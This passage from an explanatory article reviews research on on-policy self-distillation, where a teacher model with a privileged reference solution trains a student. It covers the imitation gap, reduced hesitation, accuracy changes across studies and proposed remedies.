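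Nearly all the evidence comes from competition mathematics, where a strong enough student could find the solution unaided.

### How the method works

Robert and Qader describe one round of training. The student reads a problem and writes an answer, which the original version of the method cuts off at 1,024 tokens. The teacher is a frozen copy of the starting model. Its prompt contains the problem, the reference solution and an instruction to reason through the problem afresh, but it doesn't write anything. It reads the student's answer and, at every position, assigns a probability to each of about 150,000 tokens that could come next. The student does the same without the solution. The loss at each position is

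Σ_v p_T(v) · log(p_T(v) / p_S(v)),

where p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v. It is zero when they agree. Training changes only the student, raising the tokens that the teacher rates higher and lowering the rest.

Suppose the student is halfway through a correct solution and gives 20% to "Wait" and 50% to "So" as the next word. The teacher, whose prompt shows that the work so far is right, gives 2% to "Wait" and 85% to "So". Training the student to match the teacher makes it less likely to stop and check at such points, although the student had no information showing that this check was unnecessary.

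The attraction is that the developer gets feedback on every token without needing a larger model as teacher.

### A driver who can see round the corner

Suppose a driving instructor hears by radio whether the road beyond a blind bend is clear, which it is four times out of five. The instructor takes the bend at full speed when the road is clear and stops when it isn't. The bend looks the same every time to a learner without the radio, so a learner who imitates the instructor perfectly will drive at full speed 80% of the time and stop 20% of the time, at random. That learner will drive at full speed into a blocked road on 16% of bends (0.8 × 0.2). Slowing down to look would be better, but the instructor never demonstrates this, just as the teacher in the earlier example never opened the locked door.

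Weihs and colleagues use the term "imitation gap" for the difference between the teacher's behavior and what the student learns from it. In one of their examples, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end, and can see only a short distance. Its best plan is to walk to one end and turn back if the goal isn't there. A teacher that knows where the goal is walks straight to it. A student that copies this teacher steps left or right at random until it gets close to an end.

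*Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* (Warrington and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a frozen lake with patches of weak ice. A teacher that knows where the ice is weak can cross safely, while a learner that can't tell may do better to go around the lake. The paper proposes training the teacher too, so that its advice maximizes the learner's reward, which here could mean teaching the learner to go around.

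*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a second problem with sequence models, called self-delusion. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and a model learns from the records of an expert who always knows which to open. The opened box in these records always contains the prize, so when the model later opens a box at random, it treats its own choice as evidence and predicts a prize with certainty. Similarly, a model that has just made up an age may continue as if the article had stated that age.

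Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five slot machines. In two of three runs, a model that treated its own past choices as evidence settled on the wrong machine. When it learned only from the results of those choices, it found the best machine in all three runs. For models trained from examples, they propose having the expert say what it would do at each point in the learner's own attempt. On-policy self-distillation has this form, since the teacher scores text that the student wrote. This can stop the student from treating its own choice of box as evidence, but the student still has to pick a box at random, so the imitation gap remains.

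### What the student cannot copy

Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, measured how much the solution helps the teacher. They cut off the student's answers at various points and had the same model continue from there with different information in its prompt. The table shows how often it reached the right answer:

| Added to the prompt | Student had failed, 1.7B model | Student had failed, 4B model | Student had succeeded, 1.7B model |
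|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37% | 50% | 95% |
| Full solution | 77% | 67% | 99% |
| Final answer only | 61% | 59% | 98% |
| Solution to another problem | 32% | 37% | 91% |

The teacher's advantage is therefore largest where the student is least able to follow its reasoning, and much of the training happens in these cases. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, about 72% of the student's training answers never reached a correct result, mostly because they hit the length limit.

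Hossain and colleagues also prove that training can't remove all of the loss. The best student averages over the teachers it might be copying, as in the hospital example. The loss that remains is I(A; R | Z), the information that the solution R adds about the teacher's next token A, given Z, the problem and the answer so far. For the driver, this loss is 0.50 in natural logarithms, however long the learner practices.

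This proof fits the driver example better than it fits mathematics, because no amount of skill would remove the loss for the cyclist's age. If every math problem in the training set has exactly one reference solution, the problem determines R, the formula gives zero, and a student of unlimited ability could match the teacher perfectly. Limited skill stops a real student from doing so, which would explain why the teacher's advantage on failed answers shrank from 40 points to 17 in the larger model.

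Feng, Feng and Chen (2026) prove in *PAST* that a teacher can succeed every time and teach the student nothing. Suppose the task is to write ten letters, each A or B, that are all the same, and the student picks each letter at random. A teacher that has seen the student's whole answer could write the last letter of that answer ten times and always succeed. But that letter is equally likely to be A or B, so on average the teacher's advice at each position is 50% A and 50% B. The student already picks letters with those odds, so its success rate stays at 0.2%.

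### Fewer second thoughts

The claim that informed teachers stop hesitating comes from Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*. They gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 hard math problems and counted how often it used ten words that tend to signal doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". The last column is calculated from their averages.

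| Added to the prompt | Correct | Average length in tokens | Doubt words per answer | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Solution without its working-out | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| Full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

With the full solution, the number of doubt words fell by a factor of about 20, mostly because the answers were shorter. The density of doubt words fell by a factor of three.

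The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct answers, written either without help or with the solution in view. Training on the unaided answers hardly changed its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem competition (54.8% to 51.0%), but training on the others lowered it to 20.2%. The answers written with the solution in view taught the model a way of writing that only works when it has the solution. The two sets differed in both length and hesitation, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

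Two other experiments target hesitation more directly. Kim and colleagues penalized the ten words during ordinary GRPO training, and accuracy fell, though by less than with an informed teacher. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) had models solve problems under an instruction not to express doubt, then fine-tuned them on their correct answers, with no informed teacher. Accuracy fell from 13.3% to 6.7% for one model and from 16.7% to 3.3% for another. If the test had 30 problems, as these percentages suggest, the drops are two and four problems.

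The 17% figure comes from Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*. They trained five "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, and tested them on three competitions of 30 problems each. All five got worse. The smallest model's score fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, a relative drop of 17%, while the least affected model's fell from 61.2% to 60.4%.

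Their best control keeps the student the same and changes the teacher:

| Teacher for the 1.7B student | Accuracy after training | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 3.85 |
| 8B model, problem only | 39.2% | 3.79 |
| 8B model, problem and solution | 35.0% | 2.54 |

Learning from the larger teacher improved performance, but showing that teacher the solution made performance worse than before training. The declines appeared mainly at higher token limits. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, the trained models did about as well as before training or better, but they did worse with a limit of 32,000 or more.

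Kaur and colleagues don't claim that reduced hesitation caused the drop. Across the five models trained with copies of themselves as teachers, checking words became 17% rarer per token, but hedging words became only about 4% rarer and backtracking words about 2%. Changes that small seem unlikely to explain the whole drop.

### Gains, even from the wrong solution

Other studies report that the method works. According to Robert and Qader, in the paper that introduced it, the method raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score on the 2025 AIME from 36.7% to 43.9% at the best checkpoint and 41.1% at the end of training. Feng and colleagues trained the same model in thinking mode with three random seeds, and its average over three competitions rose from 38.6% to 42.8%. Hossain and colleagues found gains of 3.05 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, 1.98 for one with 4 billion and 0.14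 for one with 8 billion.

So the same small model, tested on the same competitions, gained about four points in one study and lost more than six in another. The difference may depend partly on whether the student reasons at length during training. When Kaur and colleagues turned off thinking during training but left it on for the test, a 4-billion-parameter model kept its accuracy. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, found that the same solutions helped when the student answered directly in training and hurt when it reasoned at length. But Feng and colleagues got their gain with thinking on, so this can't be the whole explanation.

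The gains also seem to come mostly from the teacher's way of reasoning rather than from the solution. Zhang and colleagues trained students with a teacher that reasoned in thinking mode while the student answered directly. On the researchers' own test problems, the student improved by 1.8 points when the teacher had no reference, 1.7 when it had the answer to a different problem, 2.4 when it had the right answer and 3.1 when it had a polished solution.

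Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, kept teacher and student in the same mode and averaged results over five models:

| What the teacher saw | Change in accuracy, answers of up to 256 tokens in training | Change, up to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | +0.9 points | −1.0 |
| Solution to another problem | −0.7 | −1.0 |
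| Final answer only | −3.7 | −5.0 |

An unrelated solution did harm, but less than the right answer alone. Wrong answers did about as well as right ones. One model reached 42.2% with wrong answers and 39.9% with right ones, and another reached 58.9% and 57.4%. Differences this small could be chance, since the four competitions had a total of 120 problems.

Li and colleagues' results also complicate the hesitation explanation. Their trained models usually wrote longer answers, while Kaur and colleagues' wrote shorter ones. Zhang and colleagues found that the teacher discouraged words of reconsideration in both the setup that helped and the one that hurt. Weakening the loss on those words hardly changed how often the student used them. Kim and colleagues' penalty experiment suggests that reduced hesitation can damage reasoning, but it doesn't reliably predict whether this training will cause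 damage.

### From hesitation to invented facts

None of these studies measured how often models invent facts. Kim and colleagues warn that suppressing doubt may lead models to give wrong answers confidently, but they measured accuracy and word counts. A model could write "wait" less often while solving equations and still decline to give a birthday it doesn't know, or it could hesitate at length and then make one up.

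A researcher could train three student summarizers, each with a different teacher, on articles that omit a victim's age. The first teacher would see only the article, the second would also see a police report that gives the age, and the third would see the article and a report on a different accident. The researcher would then count how often each student invents an age when summarizing new articles, and how often it still gives the age when the article includes it. If only the second student invents more ages than the first, the cause is the teacher's access to the missing age. If the third does too, the cause is the presence of a report in the teacher's prompt. Counting words that express doubt in the same summaries would show whether the students that stopped using them the most also invent the most ages.

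*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) has a teacher score the same 512 tokens with and without the solution in its prompt, and reports the difference separately for doubt words and for numbers and mathematical symbols. The same comparison for names, dates and ages would show, without any training, how strongly an informed teacher pushes a student toward facts the student can't see.

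The formula given earlier would teach the student to write "34", but the original method may not, because it caps each token's contribution to the loss at 0.05. Hossain and colleagues prove that the loss does not push up the probability of a capped token. If the teacher is nearly certain of "34", that token's contribution stays above the cap until the student already gives it a probability of about 95%. The capped version might therefore teach very few facts directly, while still changing the student's style through many small differences between the two models.

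### Changing what the teacher sees, and when the student listens

The most direct remedy is to give the teacher **less revealing information**. Robert and Qader describe a study in which the teacher saw a critique that kept the student's correct steps and rewrote only the wrong ones. The student scored 5.27 points higher than when the teacher saw the full solution. In another study, with a stronger model as teacher, hints about the steps gave a score of 71.3% on a general exam, compared with 63.0% with no extra information and 59.5% with the final answer. Studies disagree about how harmful it is to show the teacher only the final answer. Kaur and colleagues found that this kept models close to their original accuracy, but it did the most damage in Li and colleagues' experiments. Feng and colleagues instead retrained the teacher to find successful continuations close to what the student would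 write, which beat the standard method by 5.6 points.

A developer can also **choose where the student follows the teacher**. Weihs and colleagues train a second student that only imitates. The main student imitates the teacher where this second student can reproduce the teacher's action, and learns from reward elsewhere. Hossain and colleagues apply the loss only to answers that reach the correct result, and replace the solution in the teacher's prompt with another of the student's attempts. The gain for their largest model rose from 0.1 points to 3.2, but the method requires writing eight answers per problem. With the cyclist's age, this filter would reinforce guessing, because only summaries that had guessed the age correctly would pass. The method of Weihs and colleagues is safer there, provided that lucky guesses aren't rewarded.

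**Fading guidance** means showing the teacher less of the solution as the student improves. Robert and Qader describe a system that reveals more when progress stalls and less when the student is learning quickly, and report gains of 0.95 to 2.33 points. This suits skills the student can learn to manage alone. It helps little with a hidden age or name, which the developer would do better to leave out of the teacher's prompt from the start.
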